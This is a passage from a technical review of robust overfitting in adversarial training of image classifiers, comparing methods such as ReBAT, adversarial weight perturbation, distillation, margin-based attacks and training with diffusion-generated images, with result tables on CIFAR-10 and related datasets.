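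This is close to the label softening described earlier, except that the softer targets come from recent versions of the network itself. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) similarly mix the averaged network's predictions into the labels, because they attribute robust overfitting to labels that assign all the probability to one class.

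ReBAT's second adjustment is to cut the learning rate less sharply. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it divides the rate by 1.5 instead of 10, so the first cut lowers the rate from 0.1 to about 0.067. For a Wide ResNet, it divides the rate by 1.3.

The third adjustment strengthens the attack after the first cut. The training radius grows from 8/255 to 10/255 and the number of PGD steps from 10 to 12, while the test attack stays at 8/255. ReBAT uses the new loss and the milder cut, and ReBAT++ uses all three adjustments.

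### Robust accuracy at the end of the run

The arrows in this table run from the best checkpoint to the final one.

| Network and dataset | ReBAT, AutoAttack accuracy | ReBAT++, AutoAttack accuracy | ReBAT, final clean accuracy | ReBAT++, final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.13% → 51.22% | 51.49% → 51.39% | 81.91% | 78.85% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 54.78% → 54.80% | 54.80% → 54.91% | 85.52% | 81.59% |
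| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 27.60% → 27.29% | 27.49% → 27.33% | 56.79% | 54.65% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.54% → 19.79% | 20.67% → 20.51% | 47.92% | 44.12% |

Plain adversarial training of the small network on CIFAR-10 lost 5.2 points between the best and final checkpoints, while ReBAT lost none. ReBAT's final figure is slightly higher than its "best" one, but the difference is only nine test images, so it isn't a sign of late improvement. The final figure can be higher because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD on 1,000 validation images, and that checkpoint may not be the best under AutoAttack on the test set.

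Small declines still occur on the two harder datasets. The largest is 0.75 points, for ReBAT on Tiny-ImageNet, where plain training lost 3.1. Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate there by a factor of 4, which may explain why some overfitting remained.

ReBAT's effect on clean accuracy depends on the baseline. Compared with plain adversarial training with early stopping, ReBAT loses no clean accuracy for the small network on CIFAR-10, loses about 0.9 points for the Wide ResNet, and gains 2.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Compared with the same training run to the last epoch, it loses 2.8 points for the small network on CIFAR-10. ReBAT++ loses more clean accuracy than ReBAT. On the Wide ResNet, its final clean accuracy is 3.9 points lower than ReBAT's, while its robust accuracy is 0.1 points higher.

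Stronger attacks also have a large drawback when nothing else changes. Wang and colleagues kept the usual tenfold cut in the learning rate, averaged the weights, and varied the training radius after the cut.

| Training radius after the cut | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (the usual radius) | 49.89% → 43.83% | 83.50% |
| 10/255 | 50.89% → 46.13% | 80.66% |
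| 12/255 | 50.99% → 47.66% | 78.17% |
| 16/255 | 49.58% → 48.53% | 69.51% |

Doubling the radius removes most of the decline but lowers clean accuracy by 14 points. Part of that loss may be avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images closest to a decision boundary, whose predicted class an attack of less than 0.8/255 could change. Weakening the attack on these images improved the network's clean accuracy and barely changed its robustness, whereas doing so on the remaining images seriously reduced robustness. A uniform increase like that of ReBAT++ may therefore lose clean accuracy by strengthening the attack on images where that adds no robustness.

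### Which adjustment does the work?

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the cut and the strength of the new loss separately. The figures are again AutoAttack accuracy for the small network on CIFAR-10. The λ = 0 column shows weight averaging without the new loss.

| Cut factor | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80% → 50.75% | 50.74% → 50.65% | 50.31% → 50.30% |
| 1.5 | 50.81% → 50.58% | 51.13% → 51.22% | 50.52% → 50.50% |
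| 4 | 50.38% → 46.95% | 50.87% → 47.88% | 51.00% → 49.02% |

With the usual factor of 10 and no new loss, the final figure is 43.83%. Reducing the factor to 1.3 raises it to 50.75%, within half a point of the full method. So for this network, the milder cut and weight averaging provide nearly all the benefit.

The new loss helps more when the learning rate cut is large. With a cut by a factor of 10 and a very strong pull (λ of 10, then 60 after the second cut), it raised the final figure from 43.83% to 48.98%. When the learning rate instead fell gradually, along a cosine curve or a straight line, adding the loss raised the averaged network's final figure from about 44% to almost 50%. The loss and the mild cut seem to restrain the same late fitting, which would explain why combining them adds so little.

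It's surprising that such a mild cut in the learning rate doesn't lower the peak, because Rice and colleagues found that a higher rate after the cut gave a worse best checkpoint. But they tested networks without weight averaging. A cut makes a network more accurate partly by reducing the random movement of its weights, and averaging does that without lowering the rate. Combining a mild cut with averaging can therefore give much of the benefit of a large cut while keeping the updates too coarse to memorise individual attacked images.

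The training accuracy fits this interpretation. By epoch 200, the network trained with plain adversarial training classified more than 80% of the attacked training images correctly, compared with only 65% for the ReBAT network. The gap between training and test robustness was also smaller with ReBAT, at 9 points instead of about 35. Most of that reduction comes from fitting the training images less closely.

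ReBAT also helps networks other than residual ones. It raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 39.7% to 47.1% on VGG-16, an older design, and from 45.3% to 47.4% on MobileNetV2, a compact network with little robust overfitting to begin with.

### Do the extra epochs help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can benefit from long training once it no longer overfits. Their main evidence is a 500-epoch run that combines ReBAT with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area.

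| Training method, PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, 200 epochs | AutoAttack accuracy, 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging with CutMix | 49.59% | 49.70% |
| ReBAT with CutMix | 50.22% | 51.32% |

ReBAT gained 1.10 points from the extra 300 epochs, and weight averaging gained 0.11. Any gain is notable because plain adversarial training loses robustness in far fewer epochs.

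But ReBAT without CutMix had already reached 51.22% after 200 epochs. The 500-epoch run with CutMix ended only 0.10 points higher, a difference of ten test images out of 10,000. The longer run would take about 24 hours, compared with about 7.6 for the shorter one, based on the times per epoch that Wang and colleagues measured on one graphics card.

The likely reason is that CutMix makes the training images harder to fit. Wang and colleagues say that the small network underfits with CutMix and needs longer training to catch up, which it seems to have done over the extra epochs. To show that long training produces a better network than short training, they would have needed to run ReBAT without CutMix for 500 epochs as well, or show that the combined method clearly exceeds 51.22%.

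The published 500-epoch test used only the small network, but a larger one would have been more promising. On the Wide ResNet, CutMix already helped within 200 epochs, raising ReBAT's final AutoAttack accuracy from 54.80% to 55.72% and its clean accuracy from 85.5% to 87.0%. With weight averaging and CutMix but without ReBAT, that network's AutoAttack accuracy still fell from 55.11% to 53.60%, so ReBAT was preventing some overfitting.

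Wang and colleagues see another sign of benefit in an experiment where they added an ordinarily trained teacher network to ReBAT. The final checkpoints scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher under AutoAttack than the ones chosen by validation. This is weak evidence, because validation used a different attack on 1,000 images and could easily miss the best checkpoint by that much.

So there is good evidence that balanced training removes most of the decline over 200 epochs, but only slight evidence that the network keeps improving beyond that. After 200 epochs of ReBAT, the network still misclassifies about a third of the attacked training images. Many of these are probably the hard images that Lee and Chung identified, which similar networks fit as if they were noise. If ReBAT works by keeping the network from fitting them, more epochs on the same images may help little.

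ReBAT lengthens the useful part of a run. The small network was most robust at about epoch 170, compared with epoch 110 in plain training, although the later peak may be due to the second learning-rate cut at epoch 150.

### Distillation and perturbed weights

Two older ways of restraining the trainer also nearly stop the decline. One combines distillation with weight averaging. The other, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to keep its loss low even under small, harmful changes to its weights. Wang and colleagues compared both with their own method on the small network and CIFAR-10.

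| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final | Final clean accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51% → 42.31% | 84.67% | 132 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% → 43.83% | 84.94% | 132 |
| Distillation and averaging | 49.82% → 49.37% | 84.48% | 142, plus two teachers |
| AWP | 50.09% → 49.85% | 80.62% | 143 |
| ReBAT | 51.13% → 51.22% | 81.91% | 136 |

Weight averaging alone raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points at the best checkpoint but by only 1.5 at the final one, so the drop between the two grows from 5.2 points to 6.1. This agrees with Lee and Chung (2026), who still describe robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training and say that averaging and early stopping only partly relieve it.

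Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, proposed combining weight averaging with distillation, which smooths the network's outputs. They first train two teachers, one on ordinary images and one on attacked images, and then train a student, whose weights are smoothed by averaging, to match the labels and both teachers' outputs. Across five datasets and several forms of adversarial training, they report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy.

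Distillation's main advantage over ReBAT is its clean accuracy, much of which probably comes from the ordinary teacher. On the Wide ResNet, distillation ended with 53.55% under AutoAttack and 88.21% on clean images, compared with 54.80% and 85.52% for ReBAT. On Tiny-ImageNet, distillation was only 0.3 points less robust at the end and 2.75 points more accurate on clean images. ReBAT can also use an ordinary teacher, and with one it reached 84.20% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy on the small network. The drawback of distillation is the time needed to train the teachers, since the robust one takes as long as a normal adversarial run.

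Wang and colleagues kept the other methods at their published settings but chose ReBAT's cut factor and λ separately for each network and dataset. Differences of half a point between methods may therefore come from tuning.

### Does a flat loss prevent overfitting?

AWP came out of a study of flatness by Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They moved a trained network's weights in random directions, attacked the training images again at each point, and plotted how quickly the adversarial loss rose. Earlier researchers had found no clear link between this curve and robust generalisation. Wu, Xia and Wang say this is because those researchers reused attacks designed for the original network, which work less well once the weights have changed.

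With fresh attacks, the loss stayed flat around the weights until the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper as the generalisation gap widened. By epoch 200, the network classified 84% of the attacked training images correctly but only 43% of the test images. Methods with a smaller gap also had flatter losses. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) also examine the connection between flatness and generalisation in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*.

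But flatness goes with a small gap, which isn't the same as high robustness on new images. Of the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, yet not the best test robustness. It had ended training when the network withstood attacks on only 60% of the training images. They therefore wanted a flat loss together with a thorough fit, and they changed the objective to

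min over θ of max over v of (average adversarial loss at θ + v),

where v is a change in the weights. In each layer, the length of v may be at most a small fraction of the length of the layer's weights, such as 0.5%. Using a relative limit avoids the problem that rescaling a network's layers can make the same function look flat or sharp.

Each training step attacks the images as usual, then changes the weights by one gradient step to raise the loss of the whole batch. It computes the training gradient at these worsened weights but applies the update to the original ones. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

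A PreActResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 ended at 54.73% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.44% for plain training. The best checkpoint also improved, which none of the penalties and augmentations that Rice and colleagues compared had clearly achieved. For a Wide ResNet, the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.60% to 54.04%, and from 53.08% to 56.17% when the network was trained with TRADES.

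Overfitting was harder to stop on SVHN, where accuracy with AWP still fell from 59.12% to 55.87% under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, accuracy fell by 4.8 points with AWP, compared with 1.8 points with plain training, but the AWP network was still more robust at the end of training.

The direction of the weight change matters. Random changes of the same small size did not improve robustness. To flatten the loss as much, random changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves, and at that size the network could hardly learn.

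This is a problem for the theory behind AWP. Wu, Xia and Wang cite a bound in which the generalisation gap depends on the average rise in loss under random weight changes. AWP controls the worst-case rise, which is at least as large. But small random changes barely raised the plain network's loss either, even though its gap was 41 points. So under this bound, sharpness at the scale where AWP works can't account for that gap.

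The benefit may also come from fitting the training images less closely rather than from flatness, and the two are hard to separate. Larger weight perturbations flattened the loss and narrowed the gap between training and test robustness, but they also lowered robustness on the training images. When the perturbation limit reached 2% of the weights' size, robustness on test images fell as well. Yu and colleagues' method shifts the weights only to raise the loss on images the network already fits fairly well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from restraining the fit. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, networks trained with this method ended slightly more robust to AutoAttack than those trained with AWP, but training took 353 seconds per epoch.

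### Reweighting the path of training

Weight averaging combines old and new weights by a fixed rule. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) describes a way to learn the combination from held-out images instead. From epoch 100 onwards, the method saves the weights every 400 batches. After four such stretches, it has four recorded movements, Δ₁ to Δ₄, and replaces the current weights with

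θ_old + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + α₃Δ₃ + α₄Δ₄, with each α between 0 and 1.

Setting every α to 1 gives the result of ordinary adversarial training, and setting every α to 0 undoes roughly the last four epochs. Other values let the method keep part of one movement and discard another. It uses the values that minimise the adversarial loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images kept out of training. A finer version uses separate values for each block of layers. In effect, the method applies partial early stopping every few epochs and then continues training.

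Its AutoAttack accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 compares with early stopping and with weight averaging as follows.

| Dataset | Early stopping | Weight averaging | Reweighting by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 45.72% | 40.24% | 51.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.43% | 48.61% | 48.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.69% | 23.90% | 25.26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.39% | 17.94% | 18.77% |

On SVHN, averaging did worse than early stopping, perhaps because overfitting sets in so early that many of the averaged weights were already overfitted. A method that can reject harmful movements has a clear advantage in that case. On CIFAR-10, the gain over averaging was 0.35 points, and adding reweighting to AWP also raised accuracy by 0.35 points, from 49.65% to 50.00%. Both gains are small, given that the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.3 points.

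The method needs held-out images that can't be used to train the network directly, and it reuses the same ones roughly every four epochs. It is unlikely to overfit them because it learns only a handful of numbers each time. But it can only shrink changes that training has already made to the network, so it can't move the network in a direction that didn't come from the training images.

### Weight decay

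Weight decay, a much simpler setting, can matter as much as any of these methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind more than 20 published defences on CIFAR-10 and found weight decay values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. Most papers treated the choice as a detail, but in Pang and colleagues' own runs, a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, about twice the difference between ReBAT and the best checkpoint of plain training.

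In the usual implementation, each update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, this shrinkage alone would reduce the weights to 37% of their size in 20,000 updates, or about 51 epochs. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the smallest of the common values, the same reduction would take 256 epochs, which is longer than most runs, so this setting does little to stop the weights from growing.

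Pang and colleagues found that a Wide ResNet learned faster with less weight decay but also overfitted more under attack. A weight decay of 0.0005 worked best, even when they cut the learning rate before any of the networks had overfitted, so its advantage isn't only that it delays overfitting.

These results fit the earlier suggestion that weight decay explains why Wang and colleagues saw no overfitting at a constant learning rate, while Chengyu Dong and colleagues did. But weight decay does not solve the problem. Rice and colleagues were already using a weight decay of 0.0005 when they found robust overfitting, and raising it enough to remove the decline left the network unable to fit the data well.

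Other common adjustments made less difference than weight decay. Gradually raising the learning rate or the attack radius over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Using fewer attack steps early in training raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%, but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 2 points. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and the main accuracy figures come from the best checkpoints.

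### Giving the attacker a different goal

All the methods so far use the standard attack, which looks for the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that maximizing this loss is the wrong goal and causes robust overfitting.

Cross-entropy suits the trainer, because a low enough loss guarantees a correct answer. But a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong one. Suppose there are ten classes, and an attacker can choose between two perturbations:

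- The first gives the correct class a probability of 11% and every other class at most 10%. The loss is 2.21, but the answer is still correct.
- The second gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. The loss is only 0.71, but the answer is wrong.

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and fails. Robey and colleagues instead use the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attacker solves

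max over j ≠ y, and over δ, of [ score of class j at x + δ − score of class y at x + δ ].

If the maximum is above zero, the perturbation causes a mistake; otherwise, no permitted perturbation does. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image. Because the attacker and trainer now optimise different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum.

The attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. This takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with ten-step PGD and with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically.

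| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best → final | PGD accuracy, best → final | APGD accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% → 83.21% | 46.74% → 39.90% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| Margin, 5 steps | 87.02% → 86.67% | 44.02% → 43.22% | 41.44% → 41.02% |
| Margin, 10 steps | 85.37% → 85.30% | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| Margin, 20 steps | 82.11% → 81.72% | 49.96% → 48.67% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

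The decline under PGD shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.3 with ten-step attacks, but the best checkpoint improves only if the attack takes 20 steps per class, or 180 in total.

The APGD results are harder to interpret. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet the final network from standard training scores 2.7 points higher against it than against PGD. Standard training lost only 1.7 points under APGD, so there was much less overfitting to eliminate than the PGD results suggest. Robey and colleagues didn't test their trained networks with the full AutoAttack, but they showed that their own attack is nearly as strong. Its accuracy estimates for nine leading robust networks were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time. Under their attack, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with standard training and by 0.2 with the ten-step margin method.

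Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the attacker's goal. Their results show that changing this goal can prevent the overfitting, but other evidence goes against the broader claim. ReBAT, AWP and distillation nearly eliminate the decline while keeping an attacker that maximises a standard loss. The attacker's goal also stays the same throughout a run, so on its own it can't explain why robustness rises for 100 epochs and then falls.

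The extra computation might matter as well as the goal. Nine attacks aimed at nine different classes search the permitted region more thoroughly than one attack, and they can insert a wider range of misleading patterns. Repeating the experiment with nine targeted attacks per image, but choosing among them by cross-entropy instead of the margin, would separate the two effects.

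## Does more training data let adversarial training run longer?

More data lets adversarial training run longer, at least for as long as anyone has tested. Methods like ReBAT keep a network from losing robustness, but the network gains little from the extra epochs, perhaps because it can learn only so much about resisting attacks from 50,000 images. With about half a million extra images, robust accuracy no longer declines, and with 20 million, it keeps rising for well over a thousand epochs.

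### Why robustness may need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. Their model has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y × θ + noise.

Here θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1, and the noise in each number has standard deviation σ. The standard deviation can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), so the noise in any single number can be much larger than the signal.

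A simple learning method averages y × x over n training examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the true value plus an error of typical size σ/√n. On clean inputs of the positive class, the score averages about d, because d small signals add up while the errors mostly cancel. A single training example is enough to bring the clean error below 1%.

The errors don't cancel out under attack. An ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and every error, positive or negative, adds to that sum. When the errors are larger than the signal, the attack lowers the score by about

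0.8 × ε × d × σ/√n.

The score stays above zero only if n is larger than about 0.64 × ε²σ². When σ is at its largest, this threshold is proportional to ε²√d.

For example, suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5, ε is 0.25 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. A classifier trained on one example makes almost no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attack lowers its average score from 10,000 to about −200, and the classifier gets more than half of the attacked inputs wrong. With four training examples, the average score under attack is about 4,600 and the robust error is below 0.1%. If d were 100 times larger and σ grew in proportion to d^(1/4), robustness would take ten times as many examples, though one would still be enough for clean accuracy.

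Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, the gap in examples needed between robust and clean learning therefore grows roughly in proportion to √d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem's constants are unknown.

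The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input number is either 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, which may be why Tian and Mao saw no robust overfitting on MNIST.

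These theorems are about the number of examples, not the length of training. They can explain why a network is much less robust on test images than on training images, but not why its test robustness rises for 100 epochs and then falls.

### A model in which more data hurts

More data can also make an adversarially trained classifier worse on clean inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) studies a similar two-class model, using a linear classifier with a limit on the size of each weight and a loss equal to minus the score of the correct class. Adversarial training sets a feature's weight to its maximum size if the feature's average over the training set, after flipping the sign of the negative examples, is larger than ε in size. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the attack could cancel the feature out.

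Suppose a feature's true average is 1, its standard deviation is 2, and ε is 1.2. With four training examples, the measured average is above 1.2 by chance in 42% of training sets, and in those sets the classifier uses the feature. With 400 examples, this happens in only 2% of training sets. The larger dataset makes the classifier more likely to drop a feature that helps on clean inputs, so the clean loss rises on average.

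More data always helps when the attack is weak compared with the signal. Min and colleagues also describe a middle range, with ε just below the true average, in which the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as the dataset grows. The cause is unclear, since the rule above implies that the loss falls steadily whenever ε is below the true average.

This result isn't evidence that more data harms robustness, because the loss is measured on clean inputs and the model is right to drop the feature when an attack can reverse it. On CIFAR-10 with the usual radius of 8/255, extra images raise both clean and robust accuracy.

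### Half a million extra photographs

Among the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only extra images clearly beat early stopping. They used 500,000 photographs from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, labeled by an ordinary classifier (pseudo-labels). Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images. With the extra images, the best checkpoint of a PreActResNet-18 had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without them. But the robust error with the extra images averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs.

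Rice and colleagues attribute the 6.9-point rise in robust test error mainly to noise rather than robust overfitting. Even after the training error had settled, the robust test error varied over a range of almost 10 points, with no clear upward trend. Its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.3 points, so the best checkpoint was only 1.6 standard deviations better than the final average, compared with 20 in their main CIFAR-10 run. The best checkpoint's error of 40.2% is therefore partly luck, because it is the lowest point of a very noisy curve.

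In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet with the same number of images from that collection, and robust overfitting disappeared. They also averaged the network's weights, which raised its robustness further. They argue that averaging works best when the networks being averaged are about equally good, and that overfitting prevents this by making the later ones worse. Robust accuracy was 63.1% with both the extra images and averaging, compared with 54.4% with averaging alone.

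Robust accuracy has risen quickly since then. The 2019 paper that introduced these pseudo-labelled images is in 36th place, at 59.5%, on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive pictures, so researchers needed another source.

### Images from a generator

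Most of them used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images in small steps. Rebuffi and colleagues generated a million images with a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They made up each batch from 30% original and 70% generated images. This also prevented robust overfitting, while images from two other kinds of generator did not. Robust accuracy reached 60.7% with the same Wide ResNet, and 64.2% with a much larger one that also used CutMix.

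It's surprising that generated images help, because the generator learns only from data that the classifier could also use. But the generator produces many more distinct examples from that data, and these are harder to memorise. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, checked whether the generated images were just copies. For each one, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The closest match was a training image 29% of the time and a test image 29% of the time, so the generated images were no more likely to match a training image than a test image. With mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the figures were 90% and 4%.

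Even very poor images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the images of each class and drew a million blurry samples from these curves. Mixing these samples into training raised robust accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

Better images help much more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Zekai Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model. Training with a million of its images gave a Wide ResNet 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, as much as Gowal and colleagues had achieved with 100 million images from the older model. When the new model generated images in 5 steps instead of 20, which made them less realistic, accuracy was only 57.8%.

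### How much data does it take?

The meaning of "epoch" changes when generated images are mixed into the training data. Zekai Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images, however large the dataset. If 30% of each batch is original, an epoch covers 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images, so 400 epochs go through the originals only 120 times.

They trained a Wide ResNet for 400 such epochs with different numbers of generated images. The third column gives the average number of times the network had seen each image, original or generated, by its most robust epoch.

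| Generated images | Most robust epoch | Average views per image by then | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 54.37% → 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86 | 55.71% → 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 91 | 58.85% → 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 73 | 59.91% → 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 36 | 62.76% → 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 19 | 63.35% → 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 0.4 | 64.53% → 64.51% |

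The decline shrinks from 9 points to less than 1 with 200,000 generated images, and disappears with 500,000. Going from 1 million to 50 million images adds only one more point, but these runs are too short to use that much data, since the network trains on less than a third of the 50 million images in 400 epochs.

### Do more epochs help?

Zekai Wang and colleagues also varied the length of training. The runs with 20 million generated images used 20% originals in each batch.

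| Generated images | Epochs | Passes over the originals | Passes over the generated images | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | – | 54.57% → 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 800 | – | 53.13% → 44.58% |
| 1 million | 400 | 120 | 14 | 63.35% → 63.50% |
| 1 million | 800 | 240 | 28 | 63.96% (best only) |
| 20 million | 400 | 80 | 0.8 | 63.69% → 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 160 | 1.6 | 65.66% → 65.63% |
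| 20 million | 1,600 | 320 | 3.2 | 67.14% → 67.10% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 480 | 4.8 | 67.31% → 67.30% |

Without generated images, doubling the training time lowers the accuracy of even the best checkpoint. With a million generated images, doubling it seems to add about half a point, although the longer run also used larger batches. With 20 million, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raises the final accuracy by 3.5 points, and the network is about as robust at the end as at any earlier point. For comparison, ReBAT with CutMix gained 1.1 points from 300 extra epochs on the original images. The last 800 of the 2,400 epochs add only 0.2 points of that 3.5-point gain, not much more than the variation of about 0.1 between repeated runs.

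The number of weight updates doesn't explain the difference. These runs used batches of 2,048, so 2,400 epochs took about 58,600 updates. The standard 200-epoch recipe with batches of 128 takes 78,200 updates and overfits badly. But with batches of 2,048 and no generated images, robustness peaked after about 2,100 updates.

Repeating the original images isn't enough to cause the decline, either. In the longest run, the network went through the originals 480 times and lost nothing, but when trained on the originals alone, it lost almost 10 points in 400 passes. Perhaps the network doesn't memorise the originals when they make up only a fifth of each batch, or memorising them does little harm when it also has to classify millions of other images correctly.

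Long training does no harm in these runs at this scale, which also goes against what the stability bound suggests, since the bound's attack term doesn't shrink with more data.

A large set of real photographs can have a similar effect. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network on ImageNet, which has more than a million images, with an attack radius of 4/255. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised robust accuracy from 40.0% to 44.4% without generated images, and from 42.3% to 45.3% with 5 million of them. On ImageNet, unlike CIFAR-10, a longer schedule can therefore improve the best checkpoint without extra data. These figures don't show whether robustness fell later in the run, because the team used validation images to choose checkpoints.

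### Removed or postponed?

The runs with fewer generated images suggest that extra data only postpones robust overfitting. As the dataset grew from 50,000 images to 250,000, the peak moved from epoch 91 to epoch 365, but at each peak the network had seen each image about 70 to 90 times. The runs with no decline all stopped well before the network had seen each image that many times. With a million generated images, seeing each one 85 times would take about 1,800 epochs, and the longest run lasted 800. With 20 million, it would take about 34,000.

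The falling learning rate also affects when robustness peaks, but the number of times the network has seen each image seems to matter more than how far the schedule has progressed. Without generated images, robustness peaked at epoch 86 in the 400-epoch run and at epoch 88 in the 800-epoch run, even though the rate fell more slowly in the longer run.

The evidence for this pattern comes from four dataset sizes and one type of network. The pattern may not hold for larger datasets, which the network might lack the capacity to memorise. Zekai Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the training images fell as they added generated data, so the larger datasets were already harder for the network to fit. Training on a fixed set of one million generated images for several thousand epochs would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done it.

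In practice the difference hardly matters, because generating more images is much easier than training for 34,000 epochs. Developers of language models can't produce good new text as easily as new images can be generated.

### What it costs

An epoch takes the same amount of computation with or without generated images, because it always covers 50,000 images. Training with generated images takes more computation overall because it needs more epochs. Without them, training can stop at around epoch 86, with an accuracy of 54.6%. Training for 400 epochs with 20 million generated images takes nearly five times as much computation and gives 63.8%. Training for 2,400 epochs takes 28 times as much and gives 67.3%. Generating the images takes additional computation.

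The most robust networks are larger and are trained for longer on more images. The table gives each team's highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated images and no outside photographs. It also gives the number of images the network processed during training, including repeats.

| Team | Generated images | Images processed | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 40 million | 64.2% |
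| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 100 million | 66.1% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 100 million | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 500 million | 73.7% |

The last row, the record in 2024, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained more than 200 networks to work out how robustness depends on network size and data. The network in that row trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, which equals 10,000 CIFAR-10 epochs. One in eight was an original CIFAR-10 image, so the network saw each original about 1,250 times. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the team's formula for compute, that is at least 350 times as many as 200 epochs of adversarial training with the Wide ResNet in the earlier tables.

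The team also beat the previous record without the original images. Another of their networks trained only on generated images, saw each one once, and reached 71.7%. In a run like that, training longer means adding data, and the network can't overfit by seeing the same images repeatedly.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the test loss, which combines clean and robust performance, with a formula like those used for language models:

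loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Both B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. With poor images, fresh data stops helping sooner, because the network is learning to classify the generator's images rather than real ones.

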